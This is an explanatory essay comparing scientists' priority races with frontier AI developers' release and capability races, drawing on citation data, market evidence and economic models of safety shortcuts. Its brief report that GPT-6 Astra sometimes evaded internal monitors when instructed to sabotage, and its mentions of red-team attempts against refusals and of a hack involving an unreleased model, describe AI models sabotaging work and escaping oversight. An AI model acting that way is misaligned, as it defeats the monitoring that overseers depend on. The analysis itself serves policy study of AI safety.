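# How scientific priority races differ from commercial races to release frontier AI

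## The two races and a test for comparing them

In a priority race, scientists compete to be the first to publish the same finding and get the credit for it. In a release race, frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability, compete to put a more capable model on the market before their rivals. In both races, anyone who stops to check their work risks losing to someone who doesn't. Because of this similarity, people who worry about haste in AI often look to science for lessons, so it matters how alike the two races are.

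### Priority races

Scientists compete for credit because, as the sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in 1957, their only property right in a result is other people's recognition that they produced it. The economists Hill and Stein (2025) open *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* with that passage and give an economic reason for it. Basic research rarely yields anything to sell straight away, so credit replaces profit as the motive, and most scientists believe that the first to publish gets most of the credit.

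Newton and Leibniz fought over calculus on these terms. James Watson's memoir describes a later case, the search for the structure of DNA. *Behavior Patterns of Scientists* (Merton, 1968) lists what readers found so human in the memoir: a race between the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge and Caltech, constant awareness of the champion rival, and open ambition for the Nobel Prize.

Most races are less glamorous, and they are hard to observe because a team that is scooped (beaten to publication of the same finding) often drops the project and leaves no trace. Hill and Stein studied them using the Protein Data Bank, an archive where structural biologists must upload the three-dimensional shape of a protein before they publish it. The archive keeps each upload hidden until about the time the paper appears, usually for two to six months. Two teams were racing if each uploaded the same structure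 before the other's became public, and the first to go public won. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects. Most of the losers did not know they had a rival until near the end. Losing hurt them, but the scooped paper still received 44 percent of the pair's citations.

Hill and Stein only partly accept the common comparison between priority races and patent races. Inventors in a patent race compete for profits, while scientists compete for journal placement, citations and the regard of their peers. The race to release frontier AI resembles a patent race in this respect.

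### Release races and capability races

The American companies at or near the frontier in late 2026 are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In September, they and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

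They release often and close together. *Four AI Models in 72 Hours* (The CODEW, 2026), a business blog post, listed launches by four of the five within three days that month. They compete on price as well as capability. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) described a price war when Anthropic launched its next models in November, with Anthropic charging 20 percent less than OpenAI as it moved toward a stock market listing.

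A release combines a model with safeguards, rules about who can use it, and a price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model as two products. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

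Before a release, the developer tests the model and reports the results in a document called a system card. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the card for these two models heading by heading. The card covers biological threats, cyberattacks and influence campaigns, and includes a capabilities report by METR, an outside evaluation group. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes testers inside and outside the company trying to talk the model out of its refusals. It also describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Some results were worse than before. When testers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI published that finding on the day it released the model.

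Outside testing can also shrink from one release to the next. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute took no part in the model's pre-release evaluation, the first time Anthropic had left it out. This shows that a developer can go ahead without a tester it has relied on before, though it doesn't prove haste.

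The release race concerns models that reach customers. The capability race is a competition to be first to build AI that would give a lasting lead, such as AI that can do AI research, whether or not anyone outside the company ever uses it. The difference became visible in November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, the capability race would continue even though the release race at the frontier had stopped.

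Withholding a model from release would not end the danger either. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic now reviews models before deploying them internally, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), and OpenAI has an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

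Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had already distinguished a race with a definite endpoint from a perpetual race to stay ahead in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), though they thought the case for an endpoint was speculative. The release race looks perpetual, because a company that falls behind in September can respond with a new release in November. The capability race may have something closer to an endpoint. Gan models the stretch of progress between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever gets through it sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also includes states in the race, presumably the United States and China, each of which places enormous value on reaching superintelligence first.

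Visibility also differs, because rivals see a release on launch day but may not see an internal model for months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. The firms can sometimes hold each other to a safe pace, but this is harder when they can hide capabilities until deployment, because a firm that exceeds that pace can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The version of the model with hidden capabilities assumes that they create no risk until the firm deploys them, but the incidents that Mills describes suggest otherwise.

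### Why people compare them

In 2017 a conference of AI researchers at Asilomar, California, produced a list of principles, including one that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) collected reactions to that principle. The philosopher Patrick Lin wanted to "lump race avoidance into the research culture" and said the culture had to come first. His advice assumes that companies face pressure similar to that on laboratories. Scientists compete hard and still have norms about care, so perhaps AI developers could adopt similar ones. But if a company has far more to gain from a shortcut than a laboratory does, norms that hold among scientists may not hold there.

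Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, gave an early and careful account of how competition could reduce that care. Suppose each company values first place above second and second above third, and that money and time spent on safety could have gone into speed. If one company cuts its testing, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut testing too. They end up in roughly the same places as if they had all been careful, but with more dangerous systems. In the extreme case, they cut so much that winning is barely worthwhile.

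Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't do this. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made drug makers pay for their own failures, which raises the minimum level of safety. They saw weaker protection in AI because customers can't judge how safe a model is, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything, and the damage from a big enough disaster would exceed what any company or insurer could pay.

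Askell and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this account. It requires a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit of having been first, but in many markets the latecomer does better by copying the leader's research and learning from its mistakes. They presented their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from 2026, has since tested the question with human participants, who were matched in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development.

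Competition may also improve safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that because safety is often hard to separate from product quality, fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, but it finds that they neglect catastrophic risks. That seems right, and it means that whether racing makes developers careless depends on the kind of harm, above all on whether the company itself would suffer from it.

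### The shortcut test

A shortcut is any saving of time that raises the chance of harm or error, such as less testing. A racer who cares only about their own gains and losses will take one when

**added chance of finishing first × prize gap > added chance of harm × size of harm × borne share**

The left side is what the shortcut is worth to the racer. In a race between two, each racer gets at least the second prize, and the winner also gets the prize gap, which is the difference between the first and second prizes. A shortcut that raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points is therefore worth a tenth of the gap. The right side is the part of the expected harm that falls on whoever decides whether to take the shortcut.

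In a hypothetical race, winning is worth 100 more to a racer than losing. A shortcut raises the racer's chance of winning by ten percentage points, an expected gain of 10. It also raises the chance of a harm of size 2,000 by one percentage point, an expected harm of 20. A racer who bore all of that harm would refuse the shortcut, but one who bears less than half will take it. That leaves the world worse off, because most of the gain of 10 is a transfer from the loser to the winner.

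Saving a week raises the chance of finishing first much more when a rival is about to submit than when the nearest one is two years behind. So for each race we need to know how many rivals there are and what they can see of one another's progress.

The prize gap is how much more the winner gets than the loser. In a winner-take-all race, the second finisher gets nothing, so the gap is the entire prize. Comparing gaps also requires knowing what the reward consists of, because citations and revenue are measured in different units, and because a loss that ends a career or a company can matter more than the size of the lost prize suggests.

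The three factors on the right all depend on who suffers when a shortcut goes wrong, and how badly. The added chance of harm is probably the hardest to estimate. Askell and colleagues note that even a developer may misjudge it, since neural networks are difficult to interpret, and an overconfident developer will underestimate it and take the shortcut. The borne share can be small even when the harm is obvious. A biologist who rushes out a wrong protein structure loses some reputation, while other laboratories lose months building on it.

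The test is simple accounting that suggests where to look, not an established law. Gan's model comes closest to formalizing it. In that model, a catastrophe destroys every developer's stake, but each developer counts only its own loss, which is a third of the total when there are three equal developers. Gan calls the uncounted part the hazard externality. The developers' calculation also leaves out losses to the public, so the true borne share would be far below a third. Unlike the test, Gan's model treats income as worth more the sooner it comes, so a developer gains from speed even when no rival is close behind.

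Racers act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed overestimated both the chance of losing and the penalty for it. The test also relies on racers being more selfish than most people are. Askell and colleagues assume that companies are driven solely by profit in order to study a bad case, but say they don't find the assumption plausible. A racer who cares about strangers will behave as though the borne share were larger than it is.

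### Comparing like with like

The test can still mislead if it is used to compare cases with very different potential for harm. A rushed protein structure is likely, at worst, to waste other scientists' time. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach what the company calls the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Comparing the two makes AI developers look more reckless before anyone has considered the prizes or rivals in either race.

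The scientists look reckless if the comparison is instead between an experiment that makes a dangerous virus spread more easily and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from Google's faster and cheaper line that came out in the same crowded week as Astra. The professions and their incentives are the same as before, and the verdict has flipped because somebody picked different examples.

So an ordinary paper should be compared with an ordinary release, and a dangerous pathogen experiment with a dangerous model. Deciding which cases are ordinary and which are dangerous takes some judgement. Fable and Mythos, for example, are the same model, and the public version counts as ordinary only as long as its safeguards work. The dangerous cases also have more to do with the capability race than with the release race, because a virus can escape before anyone has written the paper, and a model can do damage inside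 the company that trained it.

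## How much more the winner gets than the loser

Economists have measured the gap between the winner's and loser's rewards with some precision for ordinary scientific papers. The best evidence for ordinary AI releases is what customers do after a launch, and it covers only part of the market.

### What second place costs a scientist

To measure the gap, researchers need pairs of teams that did the same work and differed only in who came out first. Structural biology has pairs that come close to this. There is usually one right answer to what shape a protein has, and most teams find it by the same method, X-ray crystallography. The Protein Data Bank groups similar proteins together, so Hill and Stein could match rival projects without reading the papers. Both teams in each race had already finished their structure, so the loser would probably have been first if the winner hadn't existed.

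In one of these races, teams at Leiden University and the University of California, Irvine, were studying the same pair of proteins. Leiden collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before Irvine did. But Irvine uploaded its structure a week before Leiden, and it became public two months before Leiden's. The two structures were nearly identical. Irvine's paper in *Science* had 52 citations after five years, while Leiden's in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* had 39.

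Comparing winners' citations with losers' would overstate the benefit of winning if better teams usually won, because other scientists would have cited them more anyway. Winners came from top-50 universities a little more often than losers (28 percent against 22), and teams in Asia lost more often than they won. But Hill and Stein predicted each team's citations from its record and found that the winners' predicted advantage was only 0.68 citations larger than if coin flips had decided the races, against an average of about 12. The quality of the two teams' data was also almost the same, so a laboratory accident or a slow referee can decide who wins.

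Winning papers received about 29 citations in their first five years, and losing papers received 21 percent fewer. Losing also lowered the chance of publication by 2.6 percentage points, from 88 percent, and lowered the chance of appearing in a top-ten journal from 32 percent to about 26 percent.

The journal accounted for most of the loser's lost citations. When both papers reached a ranked journal, the loser got 16 percent fewer citations, but the difference fell to 4 percent once Hill and Stein adjusted for which journal each paper appeared in. Editors at the top journals want novelty. Scooped papers occasionally appear in journals like *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, but 90 percent of those papers were already under review when the rival's result came out. A fairly small number of editors therefore determine much of the gap between winner and loser, and they could narrow it. *PLoS Biology*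 already considers papers that confirm a recently published result.

The penalty also grows with the delay. Papers whose structures came out within a month of the winner's had no citation penalty, while those that came out eight months later had a penalty of about 50 percent. This suggests that finishing a week sooner earns a scientist very little extra credit. However, some of the slowest losers may have had weaker papers or chosen to revise them, so the delay may not have caused the whole penalty.

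Losing a race also affects scientists' later careers. Over the next five years, authors on losing teams received 20 percent fewer citations to their other papers. The difference was 34 percent for scientists who had been publishing for seven years or less and 16 percent for everyone else. The less experienced group was also 12 percent less likely to publish anything further in the life sciences during that time. Losing scientists who kept publishing produced about as many papers as the winners did, and after ten years the effects were smaller and hard to distinguish from chance.

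When two laboratories of similar standing competed, the winner received about 55 percent of the pair's citations. The winner's share was 65 percent when a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, but only 46 percent when the obscure laboratory won, so a well-known laboratory could lose the race and still receive more citations than the winner.

### What scientists think it costs

If the winner of a race gets 100 citations and the loser gets 21 percent fewer, the loser gets 79. The winner therefore receives about 56 percent of their combined citations and the loser 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points, which is far from winner-take-all.

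Structural biologists expect scooped papers to do much worse than they actually do. In 2019 Hill and Stein asked them to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and the 822 who replied put the chance of getting scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent. Hill and Stein also asked them to imagine that a rival had beaten them with a paper in *Science*. If the rival's paper received 100 citations, they expected theirs to receive 41. That would give the winner about 71 percent of the two papers' combined citations and the loser 29 percent, a gap of 42 percentage points, three and a half times the real one.

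The survey described an atypical race, in which a strong paper was beaten early in the review process. Hill and Stein therefore also compared the scientists' guesses with the real races that most resembled it, and the guesses were still far too pessimistic.

| | All races | Races most like the survey's | What scientists expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting scooped | 3% | 8% | 27% |
| Chance that a scooped paper is published | 85% | 98% | 67% |
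| Citation penalty | 21% | 13.5% | 59% |
| Split of the pair's citations | 56–44 | 54–46 | 71–29 |
| Prize gap, per 100 citations | 12 | 7 | 42 |

Only 9 percent of the scientists contacted replied, and the most worried may have been the most likely to reply. Some may also have been thinking of rivals who published overlapping work without solving the same protein, which isn't counted as a race in the data.

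Even so, the two sets of numbers lead to very different results in the shortcut test. At most, a shortcut can eliminate a scientist's risk of getting scooped. Using the real figures for all races, that means avoiding a 3 percent chance of losing 21 citations for every 100 that a winning paper receives, an expected gain of about 0.6 citations. Using the scientists' own figures, it means avoiding a 27 percent chance of losing 59, an expected gain of about 16. A biologist who knew the real numbers would therefore have little reason to skip a check at this stage, while one who shared the average belief would have about 25 times as much.

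These figures cover only the last stage of a race, after a team has finished its structure, but many teams lose earlier. Among races with the necessary dates, Hill and Stein counted 1,778 teams that lost after collecting their data but before uploading a structure, and 979 that lost after uploading. The early losers who carried on received 28 percent fewer citations than the winners. The stakes over a whole project are therefore higher than 0.6, though probably well below 16.

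The test should use the gap that competitors believe exists between winning and losing. Before knowing who will win, a scientist has to decide whether to spend another two weeks checking a structure, and can't see the average penalty for losing across 1,611 races. Scientists see only a few races, and probably remember the painful ones. Hill and Stein hope that publishing the real figures will calm people down, which would be an easy way to reduce haste.

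All of this evidence comes from one field, and the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Hill and Stein point out that two economics papers on the same question can use different methods and both be useful, so an economist might lose less by coming second. A mathematician might lose more, because repeating an experiment has some value and a second proof of the same theorem may have less. Average citations are also a poor guide to races for a Nobel Prize, where the gap is surely much wider.

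### What second place costs an AI developer

Most of the public evidence on AI customers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, so switching models is about as easy as it can be. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, around the release of three models. Each model gained users very fast, and the surge levelled off within a few weeks.

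As far as Fradkin could tell, the new users mostly didn't come from rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of the OpenAI and DeepSeek models didn't visibly change. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro grew without an obvious drop in use of other companies' models. In these cases, a release did rivals less immediate harm than "race" suggests.

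Gemini 2.5 Pro arrived a month after Claude 3.7 Sonnet at less than half the price, and scored 72.9 percent on a coding benchmark against 60.4 for Claude with its reasoning mode off. Yet Claude remained more popular on OpenRouter, including in the two big coding apps that Fradkin examined. This was partly because Google limited how much developers could use the first, free version of Gemini. Fradkin also suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the benchmark didn't measure, had a stronger brand, or worked more smoothly with coding tools.

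Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, added data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. They found frequent turnover among the leading models and their makers, and that no model was the favourite for every use. This is fairly strong evidence that early leaders in the business market couldn't count on staying ahead.

They also found that a growing number of firms used several models, but that most still gave the bulk of their work to one. This complicates Fradkin's finding that popular apps use a mix of models, because an app combines the choices of many users, each of whom may have a favourite. The market can be evenly divided even when competition for each customer is close to winner-take-all. A developer that loses its place as a firm's main supplier loses most of that firm's spending until the firm next reconsiders its choice.

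A company that falls far behind does seem to lose business. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes a finding from the 2026 journal version of the same research that firms bought better models as prices fell. The median intelligence score of the models firms used, weighted by usage, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. A company still selling January's model in December would have been competing for a shrinking part of the market. Low prices alone don't win customers back, either. Models whose trained parameters anyone can download cost about 90 percent less than equally capable closed ones, but they account for less than 30 percent of use, according to a passage from the 2025 version quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*.

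This looks a little like the pattern in structural biology, where finishing a month late brought no penalty and finishing eight months late brought a large one. But none of these sources gives a split between first and second place comparable to 56–44. They also leave out people who use ChatGPT or a similar app directly, for whom habit and saved conversations should matter most. Among business customers, a developer that comes second by a few weeks appears to lose a modest share of the market, which is still a great deal of money because the market is so large.

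### Why a lead might last

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes several reasons to expect larger and longer leads than these. A company with more users sees more corrections and unusual requests, which it can use to improve the model and attract still more users. Customers may also find it hard to leave, especially once an AI agent has learned their habits and preferences.

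The evidence supports the second reason, the difficulty of switching, better than the first, the advantage from user data. Claude users mostly moved to the next Claude, and most firms rely mainly on one model, as one would expect if changing supplier were a nuisance. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which measured the use of openly available models, lists the cost of migrating and customers' previous testing among the things that affect demand. If user data gave the leader a strong advantage, one would expect less turnover at the top. Choi and colleagues themselves cite work suggesting that data has a weaker effect where rivals can get similar data or where extra data soon stops helping.

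AI that speeds up AI research could also create lasting leads. A company with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster, widening its lead with each new model. This effect is part of the capability race, so we can't tell from figures on what customers buy whether it is happening.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) explores when a temporary lead of this kind would become permanent. In the model, one of two competing economies gets a head start of three months to two years in advanced AI. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The gap tended to close in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income, which is a gap of at least 98 out of 100 on the scale used for citations.

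Those frequencies shouldn't be read as forecasts. In the model, AI progress feeds on itself when one parameter is above zero, and Sytsma drew that parameter from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, so more than 60 percent of the runs assumed self-improving AI from the start. The model also concerns whole economies rather than companies, and assumes that the AI stays under human control.

In Sytsma's simulations, AI that improves itself was present in 96 percent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Learning from users, without self-improvement or a growing hardware advantage, produced such a gap in only two of 4,000 runs. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. The outcome depended on whether the lead reinforced itself. In the runs where AI improved itself, even the strongest countermeasures, begun once the leader was five times as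 rich as the follower, prevented a hundredfold gap only 12 percent of the time.

The winner could get modestly more than the loser in the release race and enormously more in the capability race, even though the same companies compete in both. If AI developers believe their models will soon be doing the research, anyone who judges the pressure on them from market shares alone will miss most of it.

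### Releasing too early, or letting a rival go first

A first-mover advantage makes companies hurry only under some conditions. Choi and colleagues worked these out with a model of two firms, each with a new AI product that might be unsafe. Each firm can release its product immediately or test it for one period and then decide whether to release it. A firm with a safe product and no competitor earns 1 per period. If a firm releases an unsafe product, it pays some amount in liability, society suffers at least that much harm, and the firm then withdraws the product.

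Firms that release together share the market equally. If one firm releases a safe product one period before its rival, it keeps a share *k* of the market after the rival arrives, where *k* is more than half. If the split were 56 to 44, *k* would equal 0.56.

Suppose first that testing catches every unsafe product, and that releasing without it loses money on average. The two firms would then do best if both waited. But if both periods count equally, each will release early regardless of what the other does when

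**chance that both products are safe × (*k* − ½) > expected loss from releasing early**

A firm's expected gain from arriving before its rival depends on the chance that both products are safe, because a firm doesn't need to beat a rival whose unsafe product will never enter the market. Firms that build similar products are more likely to both have safe ones, so they are more inclined to rush.

If the left side is smaller than the loss but bigger than half of it, a firm will wait if it expects its rival to wait. If it expects its rival to release early, it will do the same, because the two would share the market and each would bear only half the loss. Choi and colleagues attribute this early release to the fear of missing out.

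An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on *k*. In this example, each product has a 0.55 probability of being unsafe, liability would cost the firm 1, and the probability that both products are safe is 0.40. The expected loss from releasing early is then 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.10.

- If *k* is 0.56, the gain from going first is 0.40 × 0.06, or about 0.02, and both firms wait.
- If *k* is 0.71, the gain is about 0.08. The firms may both wait or both rush, depending on what they expect of each other.
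- If *k* is 0.80, the gain is 0.12 and both rush. Each can expect to earn 0.20 over the two periods, when it could have had 0.25 if both had waited.

The first two values of *k* are the actual split of citations in structural biology and the split that biologists believe exists. Citations aren't market shares, and biologists don't face this exact choice, but misjudging the prize gap by as much as they do would be enough to make two otherwise patient firms rush.

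When testing is imperfect, a firm may prefer to let its rival release first and see what happens. Suppose the two products always share the same flaws, tests catch 80 percent of unsafe products, the chance of a flaw is 59 percent, and *k* is 0.56. If one firm releases early, it can expect to earn 0.05, while the firm that watches can expect 0.18. If both wait and rely on testing, each can expect 0.10. Neither wants to go first, even though an early release by one firm would earn them slightly more in total.

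Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only from the firms' point of view. If an unsafe product would do enough damage to the public, and the two periods count about equally, society is better off when both firms wait. In their main analysis, the problem changes from firms rushing to firms waiting for each other as the risk rises. At high enough risk, neither firm would release early even if they cooperated.

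The model probably overstates how attractive waiting is. In it, everyone knows by the end of the first period whether a released product is safe, and withdrawing the product stops the harm. A real release can go wrong slowly, or in a way the developer doesn't explain, and then a rival learns much less by watching. The model also has just one product per firm and no price competition, whereas real developers soon have another AI model to release.

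### How each race ends

Once a structural biologist publishes a structure, anyone can use it, and teams still working on the same protein do. Hill and Stein found that teams beaten before they had uploaded anything spent 1.4 years longer on their projects than teams beaten afterwards. The credit for being first had gone, so the teams beaten before uploading did somewhat different projects. They put more structures in their papers, wrote more about what the protein does, and more often used the winner's structure to help work out their own.

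One explanation for that loss of credit, which Hill and Stein take from earlier economists, is that a second team can't prove it would have succeeded without the first team's help. AI customers have no reason to care whether the maker of a working model got there independently. A published structure is also free, so most people don't need a second one. Customers pay for each use of a commercial model, so they welcome a competitor that is cheaper or better at their task. Both points suggest that coming second should be less damaging in the release race than in science, as long as the second model comes soon.

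A model release also reveals less than a scientific paper. Outsiders can see what the model does, what it costs, and whatever the developer chose to put in the system card. Unless the company publishes the model itself, outsiders can't see how it was made, so the loser has to finish its own work without the winner's methods.

Fradkin observes that no company can expect always to have the best model. A developer that skips some testing to win one round may lead for only a few months, which ought to make the shortcut less tempting. But it faces the same temptation with every release. If a company took a shortcut with a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident in each of four releases a year, the chance of at least one accident within three years would be about 11 percent.

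Repetition also matters less if an advantage carries over from one round to the next. A company that expects to keep its customers, or to use each model to build a better one, will value winning a round at more than that round's revenue. And if the capability race does produce a self-reinforcing lead, the loser won't get another round. The result would be as final as a scientific publication, but the winner wouldn't have to disclose its work.

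## Credit, money and the cost of losing

The form of the reward matters as well as its size. A scientist who loses a priority race still receives a salary, but an AI developer that loses a round of the release race still has to pay for the computing power it has promised to buy.

### How science pays

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained how scientists are rewarded in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). A university can't easily tell how hard a scientist is working, or whether a project failed through laziness or bad luck, so it can't pay for effort, but it can tell who published first. Rewarding priority also makes sense because the second team to make a discovery adds little to what is already known. But a scientist paid only for priority could work for years and earn nothing, and few people could afford such a career. Scientists therefore receive a salary that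 doesn't depend on winning, partly in return for teaching, and earn credit for the discoveries they make first.

Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) add that the rule of priority gives scientists a reason to disclose what they find, while an inventor who sells a technology often does better by keeping the method secret.

Stephan and Levin (1996) list the traditional rewards of science as the pleasure of solving a puzzle, priority, and money. As evidence that the pleasure is a reward, they note that scientists' salaries seem low for the training they need. A scientist who comes second has still solved the puzzle and keeps the salary.

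This insurance works well for a tenured professor, who usually has several projects and can lose one and continue with the others. A doctoral student may have only one. If a rival publishes the same result first in the student's fourth year, the student has to settle for a weaker paper or start again before the funding runs out. Postdocs, researchers on temporary contracts of a few years, apply for permanent jobs with whatever they have published by then, and applicants far outnumber jobs. This fits Hill and Stein's finding that losing a race reduced later citations about twice as much for less experienced scientists as for everyone else.

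Relying on grants can also reduce the professor's protection. A laboratory's chance of renewing a grant depends on what it has published, and the grant often pays the students and technicians. At many American medical schools it also pays much of the professor's salary. A professor who gets scooped shortly before a renewal may have to let people go.

The salary also can't replace the credit. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, call credit "the currency of scientific careers" and quote the geneticist Svante Pääbo, who led the sequencing of the Neanderthal genome. Pääbo wrote that doing every analysis needed for the complete story gives a rival time to publish first, and that even a better paper then looks like "mopping up the details". He minded this even though he was a director at a Max Planck Institute and in no danger of losing his job.

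### What AI developers get for winning

A developer that wins a round of the race gains customers. Investors may also become more willing to fund its next model, and researchers more willing to join and build it.

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the rebound to demand for the company's newer models and business products. But by the end of November, revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion a year for two months, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) described quarterly performance nearly 20 percent below the company's own projections. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn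 a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reported that OpenAI's adjusted losses were also growing.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the same quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Yet Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) described a rough patch in which users disliked several of the company's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

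OpenAI had won the latest round of the race, but it had a harder time raising money that autumn than Anthropic did. OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*), and it put off any stock market listing until 2027. Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*) but sold 1.127 billion at $83. Together with a private sale of shares, that raised $119.5 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*).

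Anthropic's new models, launched earlier that month, may have helped, so investors could have been paying for the next round. But Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted in June that the contest for investors' money was unlikely to be winner-take-all. Most large institutions would buy a stake in every leading AI company, and momentum would make only a small difference.

### How a lost round can threaten a company

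Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI.

Anthropic has also agreed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for whether or not it needs it, according to the prospectus it filed before its listing (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Chip leases bring the total to as much as $750 billion. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need seven years of revenue to cover the $475 billion alone.

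Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and in June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver. It told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

New models seem essential to that growth. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, calculated that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old. That share overstates what the company would lose by missing a round of releases, because it includes customers who moved from an older Claude to a newer one. Still, Anthropic has committed to pay for computing years ahead, using income from products that last for months.

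Fixed costs make losing worse. Suppose a company expects revenue of 100 next year and costs of 90, for a profit of 10. Then a rival releases a better model, and the company's revenue is 15 percent lower than expected, at 85. The company would still make 8.5 if it could cut its costs by 15 percent too, but it loses 5 if it can't cut them at all.

The company then has to raise money from investors who have just watched it lose. They may ask for a larger share of the company in return, or refuse. With less money, it can buy less computing power and hire fewer researchers, which makes it more likely to lose the next round. Spending on the next model is also the easiest to cut. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, compared with $2.4 billion on running models for its customers.

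Anthropic is not close to this point. Mowshowitz calculated that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Its revenue still grew 45 percent in the quarter when it lost ground. So far, losing one round has only slowed a leading developer's growth. Losing several rounds in a row would be much more dangerous, particularly for OpenAI, which depends on investors to cover its losses.

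Alphabet can afford to lose more often. Suppose the company in the example also made a profit of 300 from advertising. The lost round would reduce its total profit from 310 to 295, less than 5 percent, and it wouldn't need to raise money. Alphabet also earns something when Anthropic wins, because Google was one of the main investors in Anthropic's listing and sells it computing power. When a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Alphabet therefore loses only part of the income.

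Even Alphabet can't spend on AI without limit. Axios reported that it planned to raise $80 billion for AI, and The Next Web reported that the building boom had pushed both Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in. Still, a bad year for Gemini would not threaten Alphabet's future the way a bad year for ChatGPT could threaten OpenAI's.

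The stock market also adds some pressure. Mills (2026) wrote in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic need to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares in November was partly betting on the capability race.

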